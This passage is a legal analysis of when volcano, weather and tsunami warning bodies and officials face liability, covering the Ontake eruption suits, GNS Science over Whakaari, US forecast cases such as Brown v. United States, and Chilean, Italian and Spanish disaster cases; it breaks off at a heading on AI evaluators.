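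Thirty-two injured hikers and relatives of the dead sued the national government and Nagano Prefecture for a total of 376 million yen under the State Redress Act, which makes the state pay for harm that its officials unlawfully cause. Japanese courts do not let victims use the Act to claim damages from the officials themselves, so no volcanologist risked having to pay. Japan also has a crime of professional negligence causing death, but it can be hard to prove. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of two former executives charged with it over the Fukushima nuclear accident.

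### The 2022 ruling

In July 2022, the Matsumoto branch of the Nagano District Court found that agency officials had breached their duty of care by keeping the alert level at 1 without properly considering data that might have pointed to an eruption. The court focused on the meeting of 25 September, where staff had discussed the possible swelling for only 15 to 20 minutes.

The families thought this was far too short. They argued on appeal that comparing the movements with those of other years would have ruled out seasonal effects within a minute or two, and that checking the agency's own records would have settled the effect of rain within an hour. They estimated that about an hour and a half of work would have shown that nobody could exclude swelling.

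The district court nevertheless dismissed the claim for lack of causation. According to Jiji Press, the court held that even if the agency had raised the level, restrictions on entering the area would not have taken effect in time.

The outcome therefore depended on the date of the breach. The families' main argument was that the agency should have raised the level by the early morning of 12 September, after two days of more than 50 earthquakes each. That would have left more than two weeks to close the trails. The district court placed the breach on 25 September, which left less than two days.

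The later the decisive evidence arrives, the more urgent a warning becomes, but the harder it is to prove that a warning would have saved anyone. The court was right to require that proof, because raising the alert level cannot protect a hiker unless someone acts on it before the hiker sets out. But the requirement also makes it harder to hold an authority liable for carelessness just before a disaster.

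### The "markedly unreasonable" standard

The Tokyo High Court dismissed the families' appeal on 21 October 2024 and rejected the district court's finding of breach. It did not rule on causation, so it neither approved nor rejected the district court's reasoning on the timing of closures.

The families did win one important point, because the High Court held that eruption alerts exist partly to protect the life and safety of each person near the crater, not just to inform the general public. The agency in Japan therefore owes hikers a duty when it sets a level.

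But the court made that duty very hard to breach by leaving the choice of level to the staff's expert discretion. According to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's case summary, *国家賠償請求控訴事件*, a decision to stay at level 1 is unlawful only if it goes beyond what is permissible and is markedly unreasonable. Courts must judge this by the volcanology of the time, the purpose of the relevant laws and the nature of the staff's work.

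Under the Tokyo standard, a decision is unlawful only if it was so bad that it fell outside the range open to an expert. This is more lenient than ordinary negligence, the test for a mechanic who didn't check the brakes. The High Court said that raising Ontake to level 2 after the discussion on 25 September would have been quite conceivable. It still found level 1 lawful, because two experts can reach opposite conclusions that are both within the range.

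A decision can be markedly unreasonable if staff ignore something they should have considered, give far too much weight to something irrelevant, or misjudge the evidence. Keeping an alert level low to protect the tourist season would presumably qualify. The time staff spend on a decision does not matter in itself, so a defensible decision reached after twenty minutes of honest discussion would not be markedly unreasonable.

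The court examined each of the signs in this way:

- **Earthquakes.** The 2007 eruption had followed a day with 164 earthquakes, about twice the 2014 peak. In 1988 and 1992, Ontake had more than 50 earthquakes in a day and did not erupt.
- **Tremor.** Tremor had preceded the eruptions of 1991 and 2007, in 1991 by more than two weeks. In 2014 it began only on the day.
- **The overall pattern.** The families said that a swarm of earthquakes, then a lull, then low-frequency earthquakes was a recognised path to an eruption. The court replied that many volcanoes follow this path without erupting, and that nobody had found a way to tell the cases apart.
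- **Swelling.** The movements were no larger than the noise. Even after the eruption, Japan's mapping authority could not say that the mountain had swollen.

The comparison with 2007 is the weakest part of this reasoning because it uses one well-recorded eruption to judge how much warning the next will give. The families objected that no scientific rule connects the number of earthquakes above 50, or the time since they began, to the chance of an eruption. The court did not really dispute this, but held that staff with so little evidence could reasonably look at past cases even if those cases proved nothing.

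The professors' silence is also weak evidence. The judges inferred from it that volcanologists in general would not have predicted an eruption from those readings. That is probably true, but an email announcing a decision tends to discourage objections. One professor testified that the agency's email had made him uneasy but that he did not know enough to argue against it, so his silence did not mean he agreed. The failed eruptions of 1988 and 1992 support the agency better, because they show that the 50-earthquake threshold had already given false alarms at this mountain.

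The families argued that if staff could not rule out swelling, they should have raised the alert level to be safe. The High Court judges answered that a warning must be based on something observed, and that failing to rule out a sign is different from observing it. This is a stricter standard than the Italian Supreme Court's test, which requires only a concrete possibility. Since volcanologists can rarely rule anything out, the difference could decide many cases.

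The families also said that the staff should have considered how many people were on the mountain during the hiking season. The court did not rule this out entirely, but held that the level should depend mainly on how likely an eruption is. The families' argument deserved more weight, because the court had also said that alerts exist to protect the people near the crater, and a one-in-fifty chance of an eruption endangers more people on a crowded Saturday than in a blizzard.

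### What the written criteria now require

The agency won partly because a note described its criteria as a guide. The families had read them as a rule under which a single sign was enough for level 2. Without the note, their case would have been much stronger, because the count of 52 was above the threshold of 50, and seeing that takes no expertise.

After the eruption, the agency deleted the note. The families argued that the revised criteria made level 2 automatic once any listed sign appeared, and that the original criteria had always meant this. The High Court held that a change made with hindsight could not alter what the criteria had meant in September 2014. This is fair to the officials, and it lets agencies improve their criteria without fearing that any improvement will become evidence against them.

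The agency is more exposed to liability next time, though, because staff who see a listed sign and keep the level at 1 can no longer rely on the note. A court might well call that decision markedly unreasonable. In May 2025, the agency widened the earthquake criterion by adding a second threshold of 100 earthquakes in ten days and counting the original 50 over any 24 hours (*御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準の主な変更点*, 2025). Clearer criteria like these make missed alarms easier to prove and will also produce more false alarms.

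The claim against Nagano Prefecture concerned seismometers it had installed on and near Ontake. Two of them, including the one at the summit, were out of order when the volcano erupted. The High Court held that the prefecture owed hikers no duty to maintain them, because the statute only required local governments to make an effort to provide such equipment, and installing it did not create a stronger obligation. The body that analysed the data, however, did owe the hikers a duty.

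The families took the case to the Supreme Court, where it was pending in September 2025, according to Particle News' *Otaki Marks 11 Years Since Mount Ontake Eruption With Memorial*. According to an online summary of a CBC Television report, *気象庁長官が初めて御嶽山噴火災害の慰霊碑を訪問 花を手向けたあと黙とうを捧げ、犠牲者を悼む 長野・王滝村* (2026), the Tokyo High Court dismissed the suit in January, but that court had already ruled in October 2024. If the month is right, the summary may be describing a Supreme Court decision of January 2026, but this is unconfirmed.

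### GNS Science and the helicopter pilots

Whakaari, a volcanic island off New Zealand's North Island, erupted on 9 December 2019 while tour groups were there, and 22 people died. GNS Science, a state-owned research institute, monitored the volcano and published its alert level. It had raised the level from 1 to 2 three weeks before the eruption.

WorkSafe, the workplace-safety regulator, charged 13 companies and individuals in 2020. GNS faced two of the charges. A court dismissed the one that GNS calls the primary charge, apparently around October 2022. The other alleged that GNS had failed to protect the helicopter pilots who flew its scientists to the island between April 2016 and 4 December 2019. According to GNS Science's *Whakaari Update*, GNS pleaded guilty in May 2023 to a reduced version that did not allege that the failure had exposed any pilot to a risk of death or serious injury.

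Before each trip to the island, GNS assessed how dangerous the visit would be and, if necessary, marked zones that its staff were not to enter. In *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited*, Judge Thomas (2024) found that these assessments went far beyond what GNS told the public through its alert levels and bulletins. The pilots had to wait on the island while the scientists worked, because a helicopter was the only quick way off. There were 25 such trips in 2019 alone, but GNS had no formal process for giving the pilots its assessments.

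GNS pointed out that its scientists talked to the pilots informally before or during each trip. It accepted that these talks had probably not always covered the full risk. Nobody had kept records, so the court could not tell how often the pilots had learned too little. The pilots' employers also ran tours to the island and had their own legal duty to assess the danger. Thomas gave GNS some credit for both points, but noted that GNS knew the employers' assessments might be less thorough than its own.

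The judge set a starting figure of NZ$90,000. He took off 20 per cent for the guilty plea and another 20 per cent for GNS's record, cooperation and spending on safety, which left a fine of NZ$54,000. GNS had observed that any fine would come out of the budget for its public work, but the judge said that holding public bodies to account mattered more.

GNS was convicted over a duty it owed to pilots because it had hired them to wait beside an active crater, so the conviction has very little bearing on public warnings. An electrical company would owe the same kind of duty to contractors it sent to a dangerous site. No GNS scientists or pilots working for GNS were on the island when it erupted, and the charge period had ended five days earlier. The court did not decide whether alert level 2 was correct, whether tourists should have received the detailed assessments, or whether better information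 would have kept them away.

GNS is also right that the offence was separate from the deaths on 9 December, but it understates the failure. The judge said that an eruption was unlikely on any given day, but that anyone present during one would always face a very high risk of serious harm. He also called a formal process for informing the pilots straightforward and inexpensive.

The island's owner, Whakaari Management Limited, came closer to being held responsible for the disaster. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice records that Thomas convicted the company on one charge in October 2023 and dismissed another. The company had to pay a fine of just over NZ$1 million and several million more in compensation. The High Court overturned the conviction in February 2025. It held that the company had licensed tour operators to use the island but did not manage or control the workplace there, and so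 did not owe the duty on which the charge was based. The outcome again depended on who owed a duty, and the decision did not address liability for the alert level.

### The risk of knowing more than one publishes

The GNS case points to a legal risk for any expert body that keeps a detailed assessment for itself and gives outsiders a simpler one. The detailed version can prove that the experts knew of the danger, and it shows what they thought was safe for their own people. If the body ordered its staff to stay out of a zone while others were in it, a lawyer could use those two facts alone as evidence against it.

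Sharing an existing document also takes little effort, so it is hard to argue that the precaution was unreasonable. The institute had already done the difficult scientific work of assessing the danger to its staff, and needed only a reliable way to pass on the result.

An assessment for a field trip can differ from the alert level for good reasons. The assessment might consider the danger to a few trained people who will spend an hour at a particular spot, while the alert level describes the whole volcano for everyone from pilots to schools. Publishing every field assessment could confuse people, especially if the assessments changed more often than the level. A court that treated any difference between the two as concealment would misunderstand their purposes.

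The law also limits this risk, because holding better information does not create a duty to everyone who might have used it. GNS had a duty to its contractors, but a tourist would have had to establish a separate one. The risk of liability would be greatest in a country where the authority owes a duty to individual visitors, as in Japan, and its files contain a franker assessment than the one it published. Even the "markedly unreasonable" standard might not protect officials who had privately judged a crater too dangerous for themselves.

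Writing less down would be a poor defence for GNS, because it has to assess the danger to its own employees anyway, and its lack of records weakened its account of the informal talks. In an earlier case, after a conservation ranger died in an eruption on New Zealand's Raoul Island in 2006, investigators did not criticise his employer or the institute's monitoring. They recommended making fieldwork safer and considering automated monitoring for dangerous sites.

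### Deaths after a warning: Montserrat

The victims at Ontake had no warning, but on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, people died in places the authorities had already told them to leave. On 25 June 1997, clouds of hot gas and rock swept down the slopes of the Soufrière Hills volcano and killed 19 people. Many were farmers who had gone back into the exclusion zone, although it was widely known to be unsafe.

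An inquest opened in late 1998, and a coroner and five jurors heard 52 witnesses over two months. An inquest establishes how people died and can recommend changes, but it does not convict anyone or award compensation. The jury found that the eruption caused all 19 deaths and then considered why the victims had been in the area.

In nine cases, the inquest found that the British and local authorities had contributed to the death by not giving displaced farmers land in a safe area. In four, it cited the decision to keep the airport open while the volcano grew more active. One man had refused to return to a public shelter because conditions there were bad. The coroner called the British response to the housing crisis grudging and tardy.

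According to these findings, housing and land policy were mainly to blame, and the science very little. The findings also make it less certain that a higher alert level would have saved people elsewhere, because a farmer with animals to feed and nowhere else to go may understand a warning and still ignore it.

### False alarms: Guadeloupe and Long Valley

Volcanologists have also faced consequences, mostly outside the courts, for warnings that no disaster followed. The best-known case began in July 1976, when steam explosions shook La Soufrière on the French island of Guadeloupe. People there knew that Mount Pelée had destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre on neighbouring Martinique in 1902, killing nearly 30,000 people.

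The scientists disagreed in public. Haroun Tazieff, a volcanologist who ran the volcano service of the Paris institute of geophysics, said that the explosions involved only steam and did not threaten the towns below. Claude Allègre, the institute's director, thought the danger was serious enough to evacuate people. Another volcanologist, Robert Brousse, reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant that magma was rising, but later analysis did not support this.

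On 15 August the prefect ordered more than 70,000 people to leave. Two weeks later, an explosion caught Tazieff and several colleagues near the summit, and they were lucky to survive. But the large eruption never came, and the authorities ended the evacuation in December, after an international panel judged in November that the danger was low.

The volcano killed nobody, but the evacuation did lasting damage to the economy around the capital, Basse-Terre. By some later estimates, it cost more than half of the island's annual economic output. Even so, the evacuation may have been the right decision, because the prefect had to choose in August, with Saint-Pierre in mind and leading scientists telling him that magma might be rising.

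Tazieff lost his post as head of the volcano service that autumn, although he had opposed the alarm and had been broadly right about the eruption. His dismissal shows that a scientist can suffer for disputing an alarm, even correctly. It was not a punishment for raising a false one. He later served in the French government.

The *Rodes* case of 1983 was about the evacuation, not the scientists' advice. France's highest administrative court accepted that the threat of an eruption had justified the prefect's emergency restrictions. It considered the danger as it had appeared at the time, an approach that protects anyone who raises a reasonable alarm.

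A much milder warning in California in 1982 drew a bitter reaction. Long Valley is a large volcanic depression beside the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. Four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the area in May 1980, and surveys then found that the ground had risen by roughly 25 centimetres. After more earthquakes, the US Geological Survey issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard in May 1982. This was the lowest of its three warning levels and did not call for evacuation.

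The *Los Angeles Times* reported the danger before the official notice came out, so many residents first read about it in a newspaper. Visitors stayed away, and property prices fell sharply. Some locals called the agency the "US Guessing Society". The notice cannot explain all of the losses, because the country was in a recession and the earthquakes had also frightened people, but it was the one cause that residents could blame on someone.

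The county built a second road out of town as an escape route, but no eruption followed. The Survey's scientists lost much of the town's trust, although the notice had said only that an eruption was possible. A business that sued over the notice would also have faced the discretionary function exception, the American rule that bars claims over federal officials' policy judgments.

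## Can weather and tsunami forecasters be held liable?

Nearly every American lawsuit over a government weather forecast has failed because of the same exception that would have hindered a lawsuit by a Mammoth Lakes business. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over federal employees' carelessness much as they could sue a private employer. But the Act has exceptions, including one for misrepresentation and one for discretionary functions, meaning policy judgments.

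Private forecasters have no such immunity, though they seldom owe a duty to anyone but their clients. Elsewhere, Chile's highest court has made the state pay for a mishandled tsunami warning, and Italian prosecutors have charged an official over a flood that computer models failed to predict.

### The storm and the broken buoy

On Friday 21 November 1980, two lobster boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank, a fishing ground about 100 miles offshore. The National Weather Service forecast winds of 10 to 20 knots there for Saturday. It issued its first gale warning before dawn on Saturday. By then the boats were already in a gale, and they couldn't turn back because the wind was blowing from the direction of home. By late morning Peter Brown, the captain of the *Sea Fever*, observed winds of 70 to 80 knots. The other boat, the *Fairwind*, sank, and three of the four men aboard died.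 The fourth spent almost two days on a life raft. The storm also threw Gary Brown, a crewman, off the *Sea Fever*, and he died.

The forecasters had no wind readings from the weather buoy on Georges Bank. It had stopped reporting wind in May, and a ship apparently hit it in August. Technicians repaired it, but by early September the wind readings were unreliable again, and the national centre that collected them stopped passing them to forecasters. Two possible replacements broke loose and drifted away. The agency then decided to leave the faulty buoy in place until a new one was ready in January.

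Representatives of three of the dead men sued the government. In *Brown v. United States* (1984), Judge Joseph Tauro of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts found the government negligent after a seven-day trial. He applied a general rule of American negligence law that anyone who takes on a service others need for their safety must perform it with reasonable care if those people rely on it. The Weather Service had met fishermen and encouraged them to follow its forecasts, so Tauro held that it owed a duty to mariners who placed special reliance on those forecasts.

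He found a breach because the buoy project's manager had put off the repair without asking whether anyone was available to do it, and because nobody had told the fishermen that the wind data were missing. On causation, he relied on William Haggard, a meteorologist who had reconstructed the storm. Haggard testified that the Weather Service had placed the storm's centre 90 to 150 miles from its true position. Correct wind readings from the buoy would have shown the forecasters that their map was impossible, and they should then have issued a storm warning by 10:39 on Friday night. Captain Brown said he would have turned back in time if he had received a warning by 11.

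Tauro did not treat the wrong forecast as proof of carelessness. Neither had the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Chanon v. United States* (1972). That court held that the government had to take due care in sending forecasts to radio stations, but cleared it because the forecasts were reasonably accurate when issued. In *Brown*, however, the agency had known about a fault for more than two months. When Tauro awarded damages in *Brown v. United States* (1985), he called his liability ruling a narrow one on unique facts. The award was more than $1.25 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's later Supreme Court brief, *Sea Fever Corporation v. United States of America* (1986).

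The government disputed causation, arguing that the buoy's wind readings were not erratic during the storm. If so, Haggard had assumed a fault that didn't exist. But the argument also weakens the government's case, because it would mean that the national centre was receiving good readings and not using them.

### Why the appeal court reversed the award

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overturned the award in *Brown v. United States* in May 1986. Judge Bailey Aldrich was willing to assume that the agency had been careless about the buoy, though he thought the opposite finding would have been justified. He held that the discretionary function exception barred the claim anyway.

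Aldrich's main objection was that Tauro's reasoning had no limit. Governments provide services for people to use, and people who use them rely on them. If reliance were enough to create a duty, the exception would protect the government only against people who did not use its services. A court also could not confine the duty to buoys, because the next claimant's expert might say that a proper forecast needed faster computers or more staff. Judges would then be deciding how much the country should spend on forecasting.

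The court had to distinguish a 1955 Supreme Court case, *Indian Towing*, in which a tug ran its barge aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark. The Coast Guard did not have to operate a lighthouse there, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. Aldrich read the case as about a false statement of fact, because the official list of lights showed a working lighthouse there. The Weather Service had made no such statement about the buoy's wind sensor. The fishermen had relied on a forecast, which is a judgment drawn from many sources.

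Judge Raymond Pettine agreed with the result, but reasoned that an agency that invites people to rely on a particular component of a service must take care to keep that component working. His reasoning would have favoured the families if the Weather Service had broadcast the buoy's wind speed while knowing that the sensor was faulty.

*Indian Towing* is a weak basis for this limit, because the government conceded in that case that the discretionary function exception did not apply. Aviation cases support it better. In *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), an appeal court held the government liable for a crash after a controller did not tell the incoming crew that visibility had fallen from a mile to three-quarters of a mile. Baum's *Legal Implications of Forecasting* describes a similar case, *Gill v. United States*, where the duty arose because pilots could not get the information for themselves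 and had to follow the controllers' directions. Both claims concerned existing weather that a controller should have reported to a particular crew.

Aldrich also worried that liability might discourage officials from offering a service at all. If the Coast Guard had to pay damages for marking a wreck with one buoy when a court thought it needed three, it might decide to mark none. This is a good reason not to hold agencies liable for failing to offer a better service, but it is less convincing when an agency leaves its existing equipment broken. The manager in *Brown* never asked what a repair would involve, so he did not really weigh its cost against its benefits.

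The families asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but it declined in *Brown v. United States* (1987). Justices White and Blackmun dissented because appeals courts disagreed on whether the exception covers decisions about allocating resources.

### The two-part test

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in two later cases, *Berkovitz* (1988) and *Gaubert* (1991). A judge first asks whether the official had a choice or whether a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribed a specific action. If there was a choice, the judge then asks whether it was the kind that could rest on social, economic or political considerations, even if the official never thought about them.

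If the answer to both questions is yes, the court has no power to hear the claim, even if the official was careless. The exception applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so it protects decisions that would be unlawful under the Tokyo High Court's "markedly unreasonable" standard for volcanic alert levels.

The claimant must also show that the government has consented to the suit, and courts read the exceptions in the government's favour. The judge noted both points in *Graves v. United States* (2026), a U.S. District Court case about asbestos in NASA buildings. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses FTCA Asbestos Claims Involving NASA Exposures* (2026) reported that the claim failed.

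Three weather cases show how the test works. On 28 August 1990, a tornado struck the south-western suburbs of Chicago and killed 29 people. Jim Allsopp, a Weather Service meteorologist, recalls in *Twenty Years Later* that no tornado warning was in effect. Relatives sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the claims in *Bergquist v. U.S. Nat. Weather Service* (1994). The court pointed to the agency's policy of not overwarning, which aims to detect as much severe weather as possible with as few false alarms as possible. Balancing these aims is a policy judgment, and a hard one, because forecasters have faced punishment for false alarms too.

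In the Eleventh Circuit's *Monzon v. United States* (2001), a man sued after his wife and her three children went to a Florida beach in May 1998, arguing that the Weather Service should have warned of rip currents. The court dismissed the claim and adopted the reasoning of *Bergquist*, citing the cost of forecasting, the danger of overwarning and the agency's policy of leaving decisions to the forecaster. The last reason does little to satisfy the second part of the test, because it shows that the forecaster had a choice but not that the choice involved policy.

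The insurers in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* (2009) had a better argument because they could point to a written instruction. A twin-engine aircraft had crashed in Georgia in 2003, killing both pilots, and the insurers blamed severe turbulence that nobody had forecast. The Weather Service's manual said that its aviation centre "will" issue a warning when such turbulence occurs or is expected. The insurers argued that this wording left the centre no choice.

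The Eleventh Circuit held that the exception protected a forecaster's decision about whether severe turbulence was occurring or likely, because that decision required judgment. Once a forecaster had decided that it was, the manual required a warning. Nobody had made that finding before the crash, so the duty to warn never arose. The U.S. Department of Justice defended this reading in the Supreme Court in its 2009 brief, *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States*.

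A forecaster who fails to recognise a danger is therefore legally safer than one who recognises it but does not send the required warning. This seems right if the first forecaster tried, because recognising turbulence takes skill that sending a warning does not. But the rule also protects a forecaster who barely looked at the data, and it gives an agency's lawyers a reason to keep mandatory words like "will" out of the manual.

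### The government's other defences

The misrepresentation exception bars claims based on false statements, whether careless or deliberate, and a wrong forecast can look like a false statement. Tauro rejected this defence in *Brown* because the families were complaining about the neglected buoy, not the content of the forecast. He also cited *Block v. Neal*, a 1983 Supreme Court case that described the exception as covering financial losses caused wholly by a careless misstatement. On that view, the exception applies more naturally to a claim by a farmer who lost money by relying on a forecast than to one by the family of someone who drowned.

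A 1928 statute may also bar claims for flood damage. In *National Mfg Co v. United States* (1954), a case about flood forecasts, the government argued that the statute freed it from all liability for such damage. The court also treated forecasting as a discretionary function.

Claimants have occasionally overcome these defences. In *Delroy v. United States* (1982), a court in Indiana held the government liable for failing to predict a storm, but the parties settled during the appeal.

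An agency that is immune from lawsuits can still face other kinds of scrutiny. After the July 2025 flash flood in Kerr County, Texas, the Office of Inspector General of the Commerce Department, which oversees the National Weather Service, examined the agency's conduct in its *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026).

### What protects individual federal employees

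A 1988 statute known as the Westfall Act protects the forecasters themselves. If someone sues a federal employee for carelessness at work, the Attorney General can certify that the employee was doing their job, and the United States then replaces the employee as the defendant. If the Attorney General refuses, the employee can ask the court to certify it.

The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Smith* (1991) that the employee keeps this protection even when the government is immune. In that case, another exception in the Tort Claims Act left the claimants with nobody to sue. A family may therefore lose its claim against a forecaster under one statute and its claim against the government under another.

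The protection does not cover criminal charges or claims that an official violated the Constitution. It also excludes state and local employees, whose protection depends on their own states' laws, and independent contractors, even when they do the same work as federal staff.

### Private forecasters and the public

A company that broadcasts forecasts needs a different defence, and in the leading case the defence was that the company owed no duty. In June 1997, Charles Cobb went out on a friend's boat in Florida after checking The Weather Channel, which had not predicted bad weather. A storm threw him overboard and he drowned. His estate sought at least $10 million.

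In *Brandt v. Weather Channel, Inc.* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed the claim without a trial. Judge James Paine held that a broadcaster owes no general duty to viewers who act on a forecast. If it did, builders could sue over concrete poured before unexpected rain, and drivers could sue over appointments missed because of a wrong traffic report. Paine thought liability on this scale would discourage broadcasters from exercising their right to free speech. He also found that Cobb had no contract with the channel.

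Paine supported his decision with Aldrich's remark in *Brown* that forecasts are unreliable and open to debate. *Brown* is an imperfect precedent here because it applied a statute that protects only the government. Courts also expect doctors to take care even though their predictions are uncertain.

His other precedents were more relevant. In one, a publisher owed no duty to readers who became seriously ill after eating mushrooms its book had described as safe. Those readers lost even though their injuries were physical, which also answers an obvious reply to Paine, that courts could limit the duty to physical injuries and ignore the builders and late drivers.

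### Paying clients

Unlike Cobb, a client who buys forecasts has a contract and a direct relationship with the forecaster. Klein and Pielke (2002) reviewed the American cases in *Bad Weather?* and found no published decision on a client's claim that a private forecast was careless. They expected courts to apply the usual rule for professionals and ask what a reasonably prudent meteorologist would have done. The client would need other meteorologists to testify that the forecaster had departed from accepted methods, and would also have to prove that it relied on the forecast and that the forecaster's carelessness caused its loss.

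Courts already judge some predictions this way. A psychiatrist who releases a patient must use ordinary professional care in judging whether the patient is dangerous, but is not liable simply because the patient later attacks someone.

Suppose a forecasting company agrees to text a building firm whenever it expects gusts above 40 miles an hour, so the firm can stop its crane. If the forecaster expects such gusts and forgets to send the text, it has broken its promise, and the firm need not prove that the forecaster's meteorologists were unskilled. If the forecaster uses standard methods and expects gusts of only 30, it has probably done nothing wrong, even if the crane falls. But if it relies on an instrument it knows is faulty, it may well be negligent. *Someone to Blame* (Klein, 2003) includes the continued use of defective instruments among its examples of negligence, along with the use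 of untested software that contains serious errors.

A forecasting company's greatest legal risk may be failing to send a forecast or warning it has promised. Baum reports that a court held one company liable in contract for not providing the forecasts and warnings it had agreed to supply. The claimant in such a case does not have to show what a good forecast would have contained.

Forecasters can limit their liability through a contract clause that caps what the client can recover or excludes some claims. According to Klein and Pielke, American courts generally accept these clauses for ordinary negligence, but they read them narrowly and often reject them where the harm was reckless or deliberate, or where one side had much more bargaining power. Some states allow a clause to cap damages but not to exclude them. A crane worker who never signed the contract could argue that the clause does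 not bind him, though he would first have to show that the forecaster owed him a duty.

Klein and Pielke prefer insurance, because the insurer also pays for the defence. They advise companies to keep checking their forecasts against the actual weather. The results can show a court how accurate the forecasts usually are, but they can hurt a company that advertised greater accuracy.

A forecaster who knowingly issues a false forecast, however, may be liable for fraud. In a 1989 case, traders in orange juice futures accused a forecasting firm, Freese-Notis, of publishing misleading frost forecasts while telling favoured clients something else. The judge found no evidence for this and saw no reason why a firm whose business depended on selling accurate forecasts would do it. If the firm had given favoured clients a different forecast, the difference would have been hard to explain as an honest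 mistake.

### The Chilean tsunami case

Early on 27 February 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck central Chile. Mario Ovando Garcés, who lived near the port of Talcahuano, heard the regional governor say on local radio that there was no risk of a tsunami. He stayed at home, and a tsunami killed him about 20 minutes later.

The Chilean navy's oceanographic service, which was responsible for tsunami warnings, later admitted making mistakes and giving officials unclear information. The authorities had issued an alert, withdrawn it, and issued it again only after the waves had struck. In December 2013, the Supreme Court held state bodies responsible and awarded Ovando's dependants more than $55,000.

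Chilean law makes the state liable when a public service fails to work, works badly or acts too late. A family doesn't have to identify the person who was careless, so confusion between a naval office and a civilian one does not defeat the claim. The facts also made causation easier to prove than in most cases over a missing warning. A man heard a specific assurance and a decision followed within minutes, much as in the conviction of Bernardo De Bernardinis over L'Aquila.

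An American court would probably have considered each part of this failure separately. Judging whether the earthquake had caused a tsunami would be discretionary, but an error in reporting a wave that a tide gauge had already measured would be closer to the controller's failure to report visibility in *Ingham*.

Prosecutors also charged seven former officials, including the head of the national emergency office and a deputy interior minister. That case ended in 2016 without a verdict, when a court suspended the proceedings in return for payments to victims' families.

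### Italian prosecutions over flood alerts

Italian prosecutors have gone further and treated a missing forecast as a possible crime. They rely on an article of the penal code that equates failing to prevent an event with causing it, if the person had a legal duty to prevent it. Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues (2011), in *The legal status of Uncertainty*, explain that civil protection law gives such duties to mayors, prefects and the heads of regional warning centres, among others. The duty is to prevent the harm that rain causes, since nobody can prevent the rain itself.

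In summer 2006, more than 200 millimetres of rain fell in about three hours on a small area around Vibo Valentia, in southern Italy, and four people died. Prosecutors accused ten people, including a director at the national Civil Protection Department, who was charged with failing to issue an alert for a storm that the charge called "predictable and expected". Experts showed that the computer models had not forecast the storm correctly, and that radar and satellite data could not have corrected the forecast, partly because of delays in transferring the data. In 2009 a judge dismissed the charge over the missing alert.

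Altamura and colleagues argue that such cases arise because prosecutors and judges treat weather models as more certain than they are. They cite an estimate that the models correctly forecast about 90 per cent of ordinary events but only 35 per cent of extreme ones, the kind that kill people and lead to trials. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they think it wrong to convict an official for following a tool that misses most extreme events. In their view, a court should acquit if no established scientific law links the official's omission to the deaths.

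A model that misses two extreme storms in three will often mislead a careful forecaster, so a missed storm alone does not show that the forecaster was careless. But a court can find carelessness beyond reasonable doubt even when the forecast itself was uncertain. Suppose an official saw a 40 per cent chance of a deadly flood, had instructions to warn at 30 per cent, and went home without issuing a warning. A court could be quite sure that he was careless. It would still be doubtful whether his failure to warn caused the deaths, since an alert might not have saved the victims.

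Altamura and colleagues also warn that if courts acquit everyone who followed the guidelines and used an uncertain model, victims' families will hardly ever win. They propose that an independent commission of experts, like those that investigate air traffic control accidents, should examine each disaster first. Judges could then concentrate on breaches of specific rules and the most serious carelessness. Such a commission would have helped the Vibo Valentia official, because the evidence that cleared him was technical and could have been uncovered without a criminal case.

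Convictions have been more likely where a forecast existed and an official did too little in response. Six people died in a flood in Genoa in November 2011, although the region was under its highest alert. The courts convicted the mayor, Marta Vincenzi, after a case that focused on the city's failure to close schools and streets. France's national forecaster had issued a red warning before Storm Xynthia drowned 29 people in the seaside town of La Faute-sur-Mer in 2010. A court convicted the town's mayor, who had kept residents ignorant of the flood risk. According to commentary from Columbia Law School, the French case and other recent ones share the premise that officials can be liable when their negligence directly and foreseeably causes deaths in a natural disaster.

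### The Valencia inquiry

The floods of 29 October 2024 killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The national weather agency, AEMET, issued a red warning, its highest level, at 7:36 a.m. that day. The regional government did not send an alert to people's phones until 8:11 p.m., after the water had trapped or killed many of the victims.

The judge investigating the deaths, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, concentrated on that delay. In March 2025 she named two suspects: Salomé Pradas, the former regional minister responsible for emergencies, and Pradas's deputy, Emilio Argüeso. Regional politicians complained that national bodies had not given them enough information, and some parties to the case wanted the judge to investigate AEMET's leaders too. She refused during 2025, on the grounds that the region was responsible for civil protection and had access to the agency's warnings. AEMET's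 staff gave evidence as witnesses.

The judge's approach protects forecasters who warn in time, and it resembles the division of responsibility in the final L'Aquila judgments. But the inquiry has not tested how Spanish law would treat a forecaster who missed a storm. The red warning gave the agency a defence that the Vibo Valentia official lacked.

### Which facts made liability likely

An incorrect forecast alone has rarely been enough for liability in any of these countries. Claims did better when the defendant had failed to pass on information it already had or to do something it had promised. The controller in *Ingham* did not pass on the current visibility, and the forecasting company in Baum's example did not supply the warnings its client had paid for. Even in *United States Aviation Underwriters*, the government accepted that it would have had to issue the warning once its forecasters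 had identified the turbulence.

As at L'Aquila, reassurance carried more legal risk for the speaker than silence. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, people on the Chilean coast had good reason to head uphill until the governor said there was no need. The fishermen off Massachusetts also relied on a favourable forecast, and that reliance won them the case at trial. They lost on appeal because the federal government had made the forecast. If a private company had sold them the same forecast while knowing that its main wind sensor was broken, the discretionary function exception would not have applied, and Tauro's findings on duty, breach and causation would have made a nearly complete case against it.

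## Could an outside AI evaluator be liable for missing a danger?

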